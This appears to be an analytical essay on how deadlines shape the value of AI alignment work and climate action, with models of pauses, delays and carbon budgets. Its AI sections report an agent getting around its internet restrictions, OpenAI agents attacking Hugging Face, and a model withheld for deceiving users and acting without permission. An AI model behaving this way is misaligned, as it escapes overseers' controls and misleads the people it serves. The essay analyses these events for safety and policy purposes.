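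Rising difficulty can also make a later deadline worse, because more time helps only if the total work grows faster than the difficulty. If the difficulty in the researcher example rises by 20% a year, the chance of success by a deadline two years away falls from 11.2% to 5.3%. With ten years, it falls from 28.8% to zero, because the total work grows sixfold while the lowest possible difficulty grows 6.2-fold. One extra researcher-year leaves the chance at zero with that deadline, but doubling the flow for all ten years adds 9.2 percentage points. If the flow stays constant, the chance of success is highest, at only 6%, when the deadline is about three and a half years away.

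If AI is as difficult to align as *AI 2027* suggests, alignment would require very large improvements in monitoring and the speed of fixes. EleutherAI represents that scenario with a leakage rate of 0.9, meaning that 90% of the effort cooperative systems put into reproducing themselves produces uncooperative labour. Even raising both monitoring and the speed of fixes 30-fold, or almost five doublings each, leaves the uncooperative share just over 10%.

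Alignment research may also bring the deadline forward. Halstead suggested in August that companies might be unable to rely on an automated coder until it becomes more honest and better aligned. In that case, progress on alignment would remove an obstacle to more powerful AI.

### When AI systems do the research

Researcher-years are a poor unit of effort if AI does most of the safety research in the last few months before the deadline. In the example with a two-year deadline and a fixed bar, doubling annual human effort raises the chance of success by 6.5 percentage points. If AI systems also contribute the equivalent of 20,000 researcher-years just before the deadline, the chance of success rises from 11.2% to 40%. Doubling annual human effort then adds only 1.3 points, because the 2,000 extra researcher-years are a small part of the total.

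The extra 2,000 researcher-years add more if they make the AI's work usable. If people instead spent them on ways to check AI research, and this raised the usable amount from 20,000 to 30,000, the gain would be 5.6 points. Early human work therefore keeps most of its value if it helps prepare or check later AI work, but loses most of it if AI could soon do the same work.

How much labour AI will contribute is hard to measure. Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet METR found that overall progress had only doubled. METR considered the staff estimates very weak evidence, because people answered informal polls with little thought and because individual productivity gains are not the same as gains for the whole company. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised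 a staff survey for its sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

Kwa, who also proposed the hundredfold range for tractability, argues that bottlenecks limit the gains from Anthropic's reported coding speed-up, though he notes that others at METR disagree. If a researcher spends half their time coding and half on other tasks that coding can't replace, making coding 12 times faster multiplies total output by only 1.85, and no coding speed-up can more than double it. In alignment research, those other tasks might be deciding what to test or judging whether a result can be trusted.

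EleutherAI measures AI labour by its effect on progress rather than by hours or copies. One unit is the amount that would double the speed people could reach without AI. Its simulations start with about 0.2 units, roughly a year before parity. The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues derive from METR's work would mean Anthropic is already at 0.7 units, while the bottom of METR's range would put it only slightly above 0.2. METR's evidence is therefore consistent with the critical period being either about a year away or almost here.

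Anthropic has shared a graph of the percentage of its research and development tasks at each level of automation over time, which suggests rapid change. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate from it and get a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. However, Anthropic is reporting on its own work, and staff told METR that AI still serves mainly as an assistant. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

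All this evidence is about AI research in general, and the speed-up may be smaller for alignment. Benchmarks reward work that a computer can check, but a misleading argument that an AI is safe could look much like a sound one. If AI speeds up capability research more than alignment research, automation will increase the alignment progress needed faster than it helps people make that progress. Ord adds that a researcher who delegates a four-hour task doesn't gain the understanding that comes from doing it, which could leave fewer people able to judge the results.

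Visible progress may also be misleading. In EleutherAI's simulations, if observed misbehaviour at parity is no higher than today, the chance of a good outcome rises from 35% to 60%. But for every simulated path that ends well, another ends badly with observed misbehaviour that stays within two percentage points of the first, so a clean record can't prove that a system is safe. EleutherAI recommends keeping old AI models, the settings in which people used them and the tests of the time, so that researchers can apply newer tests to the same systems. In Anthropic's published model reports, newer tests have already found misbehaviour that earlier ones missed. People have to save these records before the systems disappear, because no amount of AI labour in the final months could recreate them.

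## Delaying transformative AI or speeding up safety research

People who doubt that alignment research will finish before transformative AI arrives can try to speed up the research or delay the deadline. The stock-and-flow model can compare the two. If the field has already done S units of work and does r more each year, it will have done S + r × T by a deadline T years away. A one-year delay adds r. Raising the flow by a fraction 1/T also adds r, because the field then does an extra r/T in each of T years. A one-year delay therefore produces as much extra work as making the field 50% larger if the deadline is two years away, but only as much as making it 10% larger if the deadline is ten years away.

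In the earlier example, with a stock of 2,000 researcher-years and a flow of 1,000 a year, the extra year raises the chance of success by 3.6 percentage points when T is 2 and by 1.3 points when T is 10. The extra year adds about a third of a doubling of total work in the first case and about a ninth in the second.

Growth in the field makes a delay more valuable, because the delay adds a year at the end, when the field is largest. The table shows the gain from one more year, in percentage points.

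| Yearly growth in the flow | 2 years left | 5 years left | 10 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 4.7 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 100% | 9.5 | 10.9 | – |

If the flow doubles every year, the last year before the deadline accounts for about half of all the new work, and one more year would add slightly more than all the new work before it. The gain from that extra year approaches 11.2 points, the value of a full doubling. The last cell is empty because the total would pass the highest plausible difficulty before the deadline anyway.

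Unlike a larger field, a delay also provides more time for steps that have to happen in order. In Soares's example, where the longest pieces of work take 25 years, no number of extra people can meet a deadline 24 years away, but one more year makes success possible. In the milder example, the chain of steps has a 10% chance of fitting into two years. If it has a 16% chance of fitting into three, a year's delay adds 1.2 percentage points to the chance of success, while doing the same amount of extra work in the original two years adds 0.4.

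### The argument for buying time

In a 2022 forum post, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez recommended that 40–60% of alignment researchers work on "buying time", up from the roughly 20% they thought were doing so. Delaying AI by a year gives everyone in the field another year to work, including the few people whose research might be worth 50 to 100 times the median researcher's. In a field of 1,000, a delay of less than four days would add as many researcher-years as one person working for ten years.

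A four-day delay could still be hard to achieve. Suppose 30,000 people are making AI more capable, and a campaigner cancels out the work of one of them. Ten years of this would delay AI by about three hours and give safety researchers an extra third of a researcher-year. The campaigner would have to offset 30 people to do as much good as an ordinary safety researcher.

Larsen and his co-authors thought this kind of leverage was achievable through tests that could persuade a company to hold back a dangerous model, papers that demonstrate alignment failures in real systems, and discussions with company leaders. They valued time just before the deadline most, because the field would be largest then and AI assistants might make a year of research 5 to 10 times as valuable. At five times the value, an extra year in the two-year example adds 13.0 points instead of 3.6.

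*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compared the gain from delaying superintelligent AI, meaning AI much smarter than the best human minds in nearly every field, with the other dangers people would face in the meantime. McAleese guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research might lower that risk by one percentage point.

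McAleese divides the other dangers into two kinds. State risks, such as asteroid strikes and nuclear war, accumulate for as long as people are exposed to them. Ord's estimates for these in *The Precipice* add up to about 0.003% a year, roughly 1/300 of the gain from waiting. Step risks come with a single event, such as the arrival of a dangerous new technology. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other future technologies add up to about 8% over the century. That averages 0.08 percentage points a year, still far below the one-point gain from waiting, but much of the risk could fall within a few years. McAleese thinks one more year of delay may still reduce the total risk, but a delay of centuries probably wouldn't.

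This conclusion depends heavily on the figure of one point a year, which McAleese calls very uncertain. That figure is close to the 1.3 points in the ten-year example, but both are illustrations, so their closeness isn't evidence for either.

Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar case in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now worries that AI is speeding up its own development, and that a more capable version of the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage.

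In the researcher example with two years left, two extra years add 6.5 percentage points to the chance of success, as much as doubling the field until the deadline, but the chance of failure is still 82%. Amodei's claim therefore holds only if the problem is easier or the research is much more productive than the example assumes. He expects the research to be productive, calling current models an almost endless gold mine of insight.

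Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees about how much time people need. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, even if AI helps with the safety research.

### What a delay costs people alive today

A delay also postpones whatever good AI would do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to having a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, so the loss of future generations does not make extinction worse.

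In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. Aligned superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to 1,400 years, the life expectancy of someone who always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now beats never launching it when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. But waiting can also lower the risk, so Bostrom's next model asks how long to wait:

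best delay = (1/k) × ln[p × (m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of an immediate launch. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. If safety work reduces the risk by a fraction g each year, then k = −ln(1 − g). When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The table applies the formula to several cases.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
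|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 0.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 0.7 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if safety progress is very fast, and often pointless if it is very slow. The longest delays make sense when the initial risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

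Whether delay is better depends heavily on the moral premise. With McAleese's figures, a 50% risk that falls by one percentage point a year, Bostrom's model favours launching at once. During a year's delay 2.5% of people die, and half of them would have survived an immediate launch and lived for centuries. These deaths reduce the share of people who get such long lives by about 1.2 points, while the lower risk raises it by only one. McAleese's paper leans towards delay because it counts only existential catastrophes, not ordinary deaths.

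However, Bostrom's model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. He says that 170,000 people die each day, about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. The model's rate is more than three times as high because it assumes a constant death rate that leaves people 40 years on average. This means many die early, whereas most real deaths come in old age. At 0.75%, the first year of delay on McAleese's figures loses about 0.4 points and gains one, so even a person-affecting view would favour it. The best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year would rise from eight months to roughly ten years.

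In Bostrom's analysis, the best delay is shorter if superintelligence would greatly improve people's lives as well as extend them, but longer if people are unwilling to gamble the years they already expect to live. Old, ill and poor people generally have more reason to want an early launch.

Bostrom's practical advice comes from a model in which the rate of safety progress changes over time. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors, so progress is moderate. Once they have AGI, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers can also test the system,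 he recommends basing the length of the pause on the results.

Larsen and colleagues also prefer to spend time at the end, but they would slow the approach to AGI too, whereas Bostrom would often speed it up. Bostrom's plan depends on the burst of safety progress he expects once AGI exists, and on the system doing little harm before launch. OpenAI has since cast doubt on the second condition. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying that the risks of developing and testing models internally also grow as the models become more capable.

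### How a pause can fail

When one company slows down, the deadline moves only until a rival builds the system. Suppose the leading developer is two years from building a dangerous system and its nearest rival is six months behind. The leader has a 90% chance of using whatever alignment methods exist, and the less careful rival has a 60% chance. Without a pause, the chance of success is 0.9 × 11.2%, or 10.0%. If the leader pauses for just under six months, researchers gain half a year, the leader still finishes first, and the chance rises to 11.7%. If it pauses for seven months, the rival finishes first and the chance falls to 7.8%. A pause by one company therefore has its own threshold, which is the length of the company's lead.

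In 2022, Larsen and his co-authors guessed that the leading companies were more than six months ahead of less safety-minded competitors. Larsen considered the risk of being overtaken the strongest argument against buying time. In 2026, Bostrom found it unclear which developer was ahead and put any lead at a few months. He still prefers a pause by the leader to a government ban, partly because the pause would end by itself when a competitor caught up. He fears a ban could push the work into military programmes or become permanent.

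Between countries, the lead of the United States over China limits how long a slowdown can last. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants any slowdown to happen without China overtaking the United States, with the help of restrictions on advanced chips. Lifland thinks the slowdown would have to last much longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

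Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's September proposal. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported it.

Computing power can also build up during a pause, which forecasters call a hardware overhang. If companies stop training for a year but keep buying chips, and the spare capacity then lets them make up eight months of lost progress, the pause has moved the deadline by only four months. Bostrom warns that a sudden advance after a pause could be more dangerous than steady progress, because people would have had less practice with weaker systems. McAleese adds that cheap hardware would let more teams build superintelligence, including some that couldn't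 afford safety staff, and suggests slowing hardware progress too.

A pause may also come too early for researchers to make good use of it. If a year of work on primitive models is worth a tenth as much as an ordinary year, it adds 0.4 points in the two-year example, compared with 13.0 for a year with good AI assistants. Bostrom also expects people who found a first pause pointless to be less willing to try again, so an early pause could prevent a later one.

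### What the 2026 pauses delayed

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold at the time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two reasons: the Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that the company's Astra model might have critical hacking abilities.

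OpenAI used the time mainly for security. Staff hardened training environments, tested them for weaknesses by attacking them, and expanded the monitoring of models that use tools. The company also ran smaller training experiments to gather evidence about alignment. But the new security rules interrupted some research, and many workloads had to wait for engineers to move them to safer environments. OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work, which suggests that some of it had stopped too. In the stock-and-flow model, extra time has no value if the flow of safety work falls to zero.

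OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises a later OpenAI essay, which says the company used this pause for safety and security work even though pausing put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of a separate model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to proceed without permission. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi notes that OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further. The cancellation may therefore not have delayed the next generation of models.

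thezvi suggested that Anthropic, now in the stronger position, could return the favour by holding back its own largest models until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. Six weeks later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic has delayed an earlier stage of development. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei says this let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He doesn't give a comparable figure for alignment research. At the rate in the researcher example, six weeks of research is about 115 researcher-years, which would add 0.5 points with two years left. Even that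 gain assumes that Anthropic's schedule sets the deadline for everyone.

Outsiders can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that the company decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. The article does accept that there was some delay. Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its October stock-market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

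Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the offer badly inadequate and supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits would total 12 weeks, but the real delay would be shorter because staff can carry on with older models in the meantime.

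Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days per generation. Over six generations, that would add at most 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" in his first essay. He still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

### When safety research brings the deadline forward

Anthropic's waiting period exempts alignment, security and safety work, so safety researchers can use each new model two weeks before capability researchers. This is a small example of differential technological development. Bostrom's definition, which McAleese quotes from *Superintelligence* (2014), recommends slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce it. These two measures correspond to moving the deadline and increasing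 the flow of safety work.

The policy is hard to apply when one project does both. Suppose a safety project adds w researcher-years of useful work but also brings the deadline b years closer. It increases the total work done in time only if

w > r × b

where r is the field's yearly flow near the deadline. With a flow of 1,000, a team of 100 people who work for a year can bring AI forward by up to five weeks before they do more harm than good. If the flow has grown to 5,000 by the deadline, the limit is about one week.

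Anthropic's strategy involves this trade-off. Amodei argues that a careful company can push its rivals towards safer practices and has more influence when it leads, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that other companies then race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, which is a bad trade-off if the best practices are still inadequate. To settle the disagreement, we would need to estimate how much sooner AI will arrive because Anthropic exists, and neither argument includes such an estimate.

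Research that makes AI more reliable is especially likely to shorten the deadline. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model deceived users and exceeded its instructions, so a method that fixed these faults might have allowed its release. Monitoring seems less likely to shorten the deadline, since OpenAI's system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. But it can still do so if it leads a company to restart training that would otherwise have stayed on hold.

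The difference between delaying transformative AI and speeding up safety research matters less if the deadline depends on the safety work. In its November essay, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. If every developer followed such a rule and the tests of those safeguards were reliable, finishing the safeguards sooner would bring AI forward but still leave enough time for alignment. If the tests were unreliable, a method that only helped models pass them would shorten the deadline without adding any useful safety work.

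## Carbon budgets, 1.5°C and tipping points

In climate policy too, the deadline depends on what people do before it arrives. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments aim to keep warming since 1850–1900 well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The faster the world emits carbon dioxide, the sooner it will pass these limits. The remaining carbon budget is the total carbon dioxide that people can still emit with a given chance of staying under a temperature limit.

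### From emissions to a budget

Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries, so warming depends mainly on the total emitted so far and only slightly on this year's emissions. Warming rises almost in proportion to that total because several effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne in the air traps a little less heat than the one before. But as emissions accumulate, the oceans and land absorb a smaller share of each new tonne, and the deep ocean takes up less of the extra heat as it warms.

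The best estimate of the slope is 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes. The returns to cutting emissions, measured in degrees, are therefore linear, like the returns to clearing Kwa's pile of rubbish. Each avoided tonne prevents about the same amount of warming, however many tonnes came before it.

Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, turn this slope into a budget. They follow the methods of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. For a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C, the steps are:

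- People caused an average of 1.24°C of warming in 2016–2025, which leaves 0.26°C.
- Other gases and particles will probably add 0.10°C, which leaves 0.16°C for carbon dioxide.
- At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, 0.16°C allows about 356 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of that decade.
- The world emitted 213 billion of those tonnes by the end of 2025, and feedbacks such as thawing permafrost use up another 7 billion.

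These rounded figures leave 136 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, compared with the published budget of 130 billion. At current emissions of about 42 billion tonnes a year, the published budget would last a little over three years, until early 2029. The newer Global Carbon Budget 2026 estimates that 150 billion tonnes remain, or less than four years of emissions, according to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *全球增溫控在1.5度內 碳預算估不到4年耗盡* (2026).

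The difference between the two estimates is small compared with the uncertainty in either. The budget is what remains after subtracting one large number from another, so small errors in either number can change it a lot. If past warming were 0.06°C above the best estimate, nothing would be left. Forster and colleagues give a range of 1.0°C to 1.5°C for past warming. If the slope were 0.55°C per 1,000 billion tonnes instead of 0.45°C, the same calculation would leave only about 70 billion tonnes.

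The carbon budget assumes that the world will cut pollutants other than carbon dioxide, halving methane emissions between 2020 and 2050 and making large cuts in nitrous oxide and sulphur dioxide. Depending on how well these efforts go, the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller. It might therefore last almost eight years, or the world might already have overspent it.

The budget is 370 billion tonnes smaller than the IPCC's estimate for the start of 2020, but emissions account for only about 250 billion tonnes of the fall. Most of the rest comes from better models of the particles in polluted air, which cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. As countries clean up their air, this cooling will fade and more of the warming from greenhouse gases will appear. Revisions to the budget estimate took almost three years off the countdown.

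Emissions can't stop overnight, so the practical deadline for starting to cut them is earlier than the date when the budget runs out. If emissions had begun falling in a straight line at the start of 2026, they would have had to reach net zero, where people remove as much carbon dioxide as they emit, 6.2 years later. They would have averaged 21 billion tonnes a year over that period, using up the budget of 130 billion tonnes. Each year of delay shortens the time available for the decline by two years, so starting a year later leaves only 88 billion tonnes and 4.2 years to reach net zero.

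### A deadline for a target

The date on which the budget runs out is a deadline for meeting a target, and nothing in the climate need change suddenly when it passes. One more year of emissions adds

42 × 0.45 / 1,000 ≈ 0.019°C

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) gives a similar figure in its Emissions Gap Report 2026. It estimates that five years of emissions, about 200 billion tonnes, raise peak warming by around 0.1°C, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Total warming is currently faster, at about 0.027°C a year, because other greenhouse gases add to it and air pollution, which offsets some of it, is falling.

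At that rate, human-caused warming, which reached 1.37°C in 2025, will pass 1.5°C around 2030. The budget runs out somewhat earlier, partly because it allows for future warming from other gases. The limit applies to long-term warming, so a single year above 1.5°C doesn't breach it.

The estimated tractability of climate work depends on whether the problem is defined as missing the 1.5°C target or as the amount of warming above it. Suppose that doubling the effort to cut emissions would avoid 100 billion tonnes by 2100, which would prevent 0.045°C of warming. UNEP expects current policies could lead to 2.8°C of warming by then, 1.3°C above the target. The doubling would solve about 3.5% of the problem if it is defined as the excess warming, but none of it if it is defined as missing the target, because warming would still be more than 2.7°C. A donor who used the target definition might abandon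 climate work once 1.5°C was out of reach, although each avoided tonne would still prevent as much warming as before.

The 1.5°C target came from politics as well as science. In the 1992 UN climate convention, countries promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but did not define it. Policymakers increasingly adopted 2°C as the dividing line from the mid-1990s, according to Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019). Pacific island states, which face rising seas, fought to include 1.5°C in the Paris Agreement. Down To Earth's *A landmark UN report says world will overshoot 1.5°C climate target* (2026) reports that in 2025 the International Court of Justice found that countries have committed themselves to work towards 1.5°C. Governments that do too little could now face lawsuits. Missing the target might therefore have sudden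 legal or political effects even if the climate changes gradually.

### Tipping points

Parts of the climate system do have physical thresholds, called tipping points, at which warming sets off a change that then sustains itself. When an ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks to a lower altitude, where warmer air melts it faster. The Atlantic circulation carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, becomes dense and sinks. Fresh meltwater dilutes the salt, so less water sinks, and the weakened current then brings less salt north.

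Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022) assessed the evidence on such thresholds in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* and concluded that even 1.5°C isn't safe. The world was already at risk of passing five tipping points at the time, according to Future Earth's *Risk of passing multiple climate tipping points escalates above 1.5°C global warming*. A map in Carbon Brief's *Global warming above 1.5C could trigger ‘multiple’ tipping points* sorts tipping points into those that warming could trigger below 2°C, between 2°C and 4°C, and above 4°C.

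The table gives more recent estimates. The coral figures come from the Global Tipping Points Report 2025, as summarised in IFLScience's *Earth breaches its first climate tipping point*. The other figures combine information from a EurekAlert! press release about that report and Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks*.

| Part of the climate system | Estimated threshold | Consequence of crossing it |
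|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.2°C, with a range of 1.0–1.5°C | Most reefs die |
| Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets | Possibly around 1.5°C; at risk since at least 1°C | Seas rise by several metres |
| Atlantic circulation | Possibly around 1.5°C | Europe cools sharply |

The coral estimate is the most precise, and the world has already passed its central value. Even if warming stops at 1.5°C, the reefs have a more than 99% chance of crossing their threshold. Healthy reefs would probably need warming to fall back to about 1°C, so meeting the Paris target would not save most of them.

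The figures for the ice sheets and the Atlantic are estimates of where a threshold might lie. The Atlantic threshold is especially uncertain and could be several degrees higher. The consequences would also arrive at very different speeds, since reefs can die within years of extreme heat, while a large ice sheet would take many centuries to melt.

### How many thresholds make a slope

Uncertainty turns a single threshold into a slope in expectation, as it did for a research problem of unknown difficulty. With several thresholds, the expected losses add up:

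expected loss at warming W = sum of (loss from crossing each threshold) × (chance that it lies below W)

Suppose five tipping points would each cause 20 units of damage if crossed. Each threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in its own 2°C range. The ranges start at 1.0°C, 1.5°C, 2.0°C, 2.5°C and 3.0°C.

| Warming | Expected loss | Added by the last 0.5°C |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 5 | 5 |
| 2.0°C | 15 | 10 |
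| 2.5°C | 30 | 15 |
| 3.0°C | 50 | 20 |

At 1.5°C, another year of emissions has about a 1% chance of crossing each of the first two thresholds, for an expected loss of about 0.4 units. Losses grow faster as warming rises, from an average of 2 units per tenth of a degree between 1.5°C and 2.0°C to 3 units between 2.0°C and 2.5°C. If real losses follow this pattern, preventing a tonne of emissions becomes more valuable after the world misses the 1.5°C target. Its value starts to fall only when warming has passed most of the thresholds and little remains to protect.

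Expected losses add up in this way even if the thresholds aren't independent. At 2.0°C, the expected loss is 15 units whether or not the first two thresholds tend to be low together. But the chance of the worst outcome, having crossed both, is 12.5% if they are independent and 25% if they move in step. Armstrong McKay and colleagues warn that crossing one tipping point can make crossing others more likely, and such cascades would raise the expected loss itself.

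### A threshold that many people must avoid together

A single planner who could set the whole world's emissions would respond to this slope by cutting emissions as long as the expected benefit exceeded the cost. But nearly 200 countries set their own emissions, and each receives only a small part of the benefit from its cuts. Uncertainty about a threshold can then make cooperation much harder.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, ran an experiment with 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips for €0.10 each and another ten for €1 each, which stood for cheap and expensive ways to reduce emissions. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Students announced non-binding pledges and then chose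 how many chips to buy. After they had chosen, a computerised wheel drew the threshold from a range everyone knew.

To show why the range matters, the table gives the expected value of one more €1 chip when the group is just short of the top of the range.

| Threshold, in chips | Value to the buyer | Value to the whole group | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 | €150.50 | 8 of 10 |
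| 145–155 | €1.55 | €15.50 | 4 of 10 for certain; the rest had at least a 30% chance |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | €8.00 | None |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | €5.50 | None |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | €2.00 | None; one group lowered the risk by 7% |

The chip is worth more than €1 to the group in every row, so a planner would always buy enough chips to reach the top of the range. Its value to the individual buyer falls below €1 once the range is wider than 15.8 chips. The students' behaviour changed sharply at about that point, although the average threshold was always 150. Pledges also became much less reliable. With a known threshold, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but with the widest range only 18% did.

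As in the chicken example, each contribution had a small chance of a large effect. But nine-tenths of the loss that a student's chip might prevent would have fallen on other people. Under uncertainty, students therefore no longer had a selfish reason to buy more chips, although the group still had good reason to buy them.

Later evidence is more mixed. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 people play a ten-round version of the game in groups of five. When the threshold averaged half of the group's money, uncertainty about it did not significantly change contributions. When it averaged three-quarters, groups with an uncertain threshold contributed less. So the harm from uncertainty may depend on how high the threshold is.

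Some groups were also warned halfway through that the threshold was higher than they had thought, to represent a tipping point at a lower temperature. They then contributed much more, but not always enough to reach the new threshold. The rules capped contributions in each round, so groups that had given little in the early rounds could not catch up. In an earlier experiment by the same team, a warning that reduced uncertainty by 70% had no effect, while one that reduced it by 90% more than doubled the chance of avoiding disaster. Climate scientists are unlikely to locate a tipping point that precisely before the world reaches it.

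The evidence reviewed in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggests that an uncertain threshold is still better for cooperation than none. Uncertainty about the date may have different effects. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) report in *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* that when groups don't know how long they have, their members become more likely to match one another's behaviour, and groups become more polarised.

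All of these are games for small stakes, and no one can spin a wheel to find out where the Atlantic threshold was. But the incentive that Barrett and Dannenberg identify depends on how much of the loss each player bears and how much one contribution reduces the risk, not on the size of the stakes. They conclude that if fear of a tipping point isn't enough, countries need to enforce cooperation themselves. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which restricts trade with countries that haven't joined.

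### Whether deadlines mobilise people

A precise target might give people the common goal that an uncertain physical threshold doesn't. In October 2018, the IPCC reported that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the same rate. Newspapers turned the early end of this range into a warning that the world had 12 years to prevent a catastrophe. School strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests and the British Parliament's declaration of a climate emergency followed.

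Asayama and colleagues accept that the deadline may have created a sense of urgency, but they consider it dangerous. It could encourage fatalism, because a countdown suggests that sudden catastrophe will follow when it ends, and people may give up once they think it is too late. It could also damage scientists' credibility if the date passes without disaster and people conclude that it was a false alarm. The researchers also warn that governments could use an emergency to justify authoritarian measures, or focus on meeting a numerical target and neglect whether their policies are fair.

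Experiments provide little support for the fear that deadlines cause despair. University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action* describes a study by Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse with more than 1,000 participants. Some read an article with a deadline for climate action, some read an article that mentioned and refuted the deadline, and a control group read nothing. Compared with the control group, readers of the deadline article thought climate change was more severe, felt more able to do something about it and supported political action more. Readers of the refutation also felt more able to act, but their support for political action was not significantly higher.

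The wording of a deadline can also affect how people respond to it. London Business School's *What people need to hear to grasp urgency of climate change* reports a test on about 20,000 online news readers. Half saw a headline about a drought expected by 2030, and half saw one about a drought expected within seven years, which produced 25% more engagement. In another of the researchers' studies, people were more likely to donate to protect a species when they read how much time it had left instead of a date.

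These studies measured clicks, donations and opinions soon after people read a message and before the deadline. They are good evidence that such messages don't cause immediate despair, but they can't show how people react after a deadline has passed, which is when the loss of credibility would occur.

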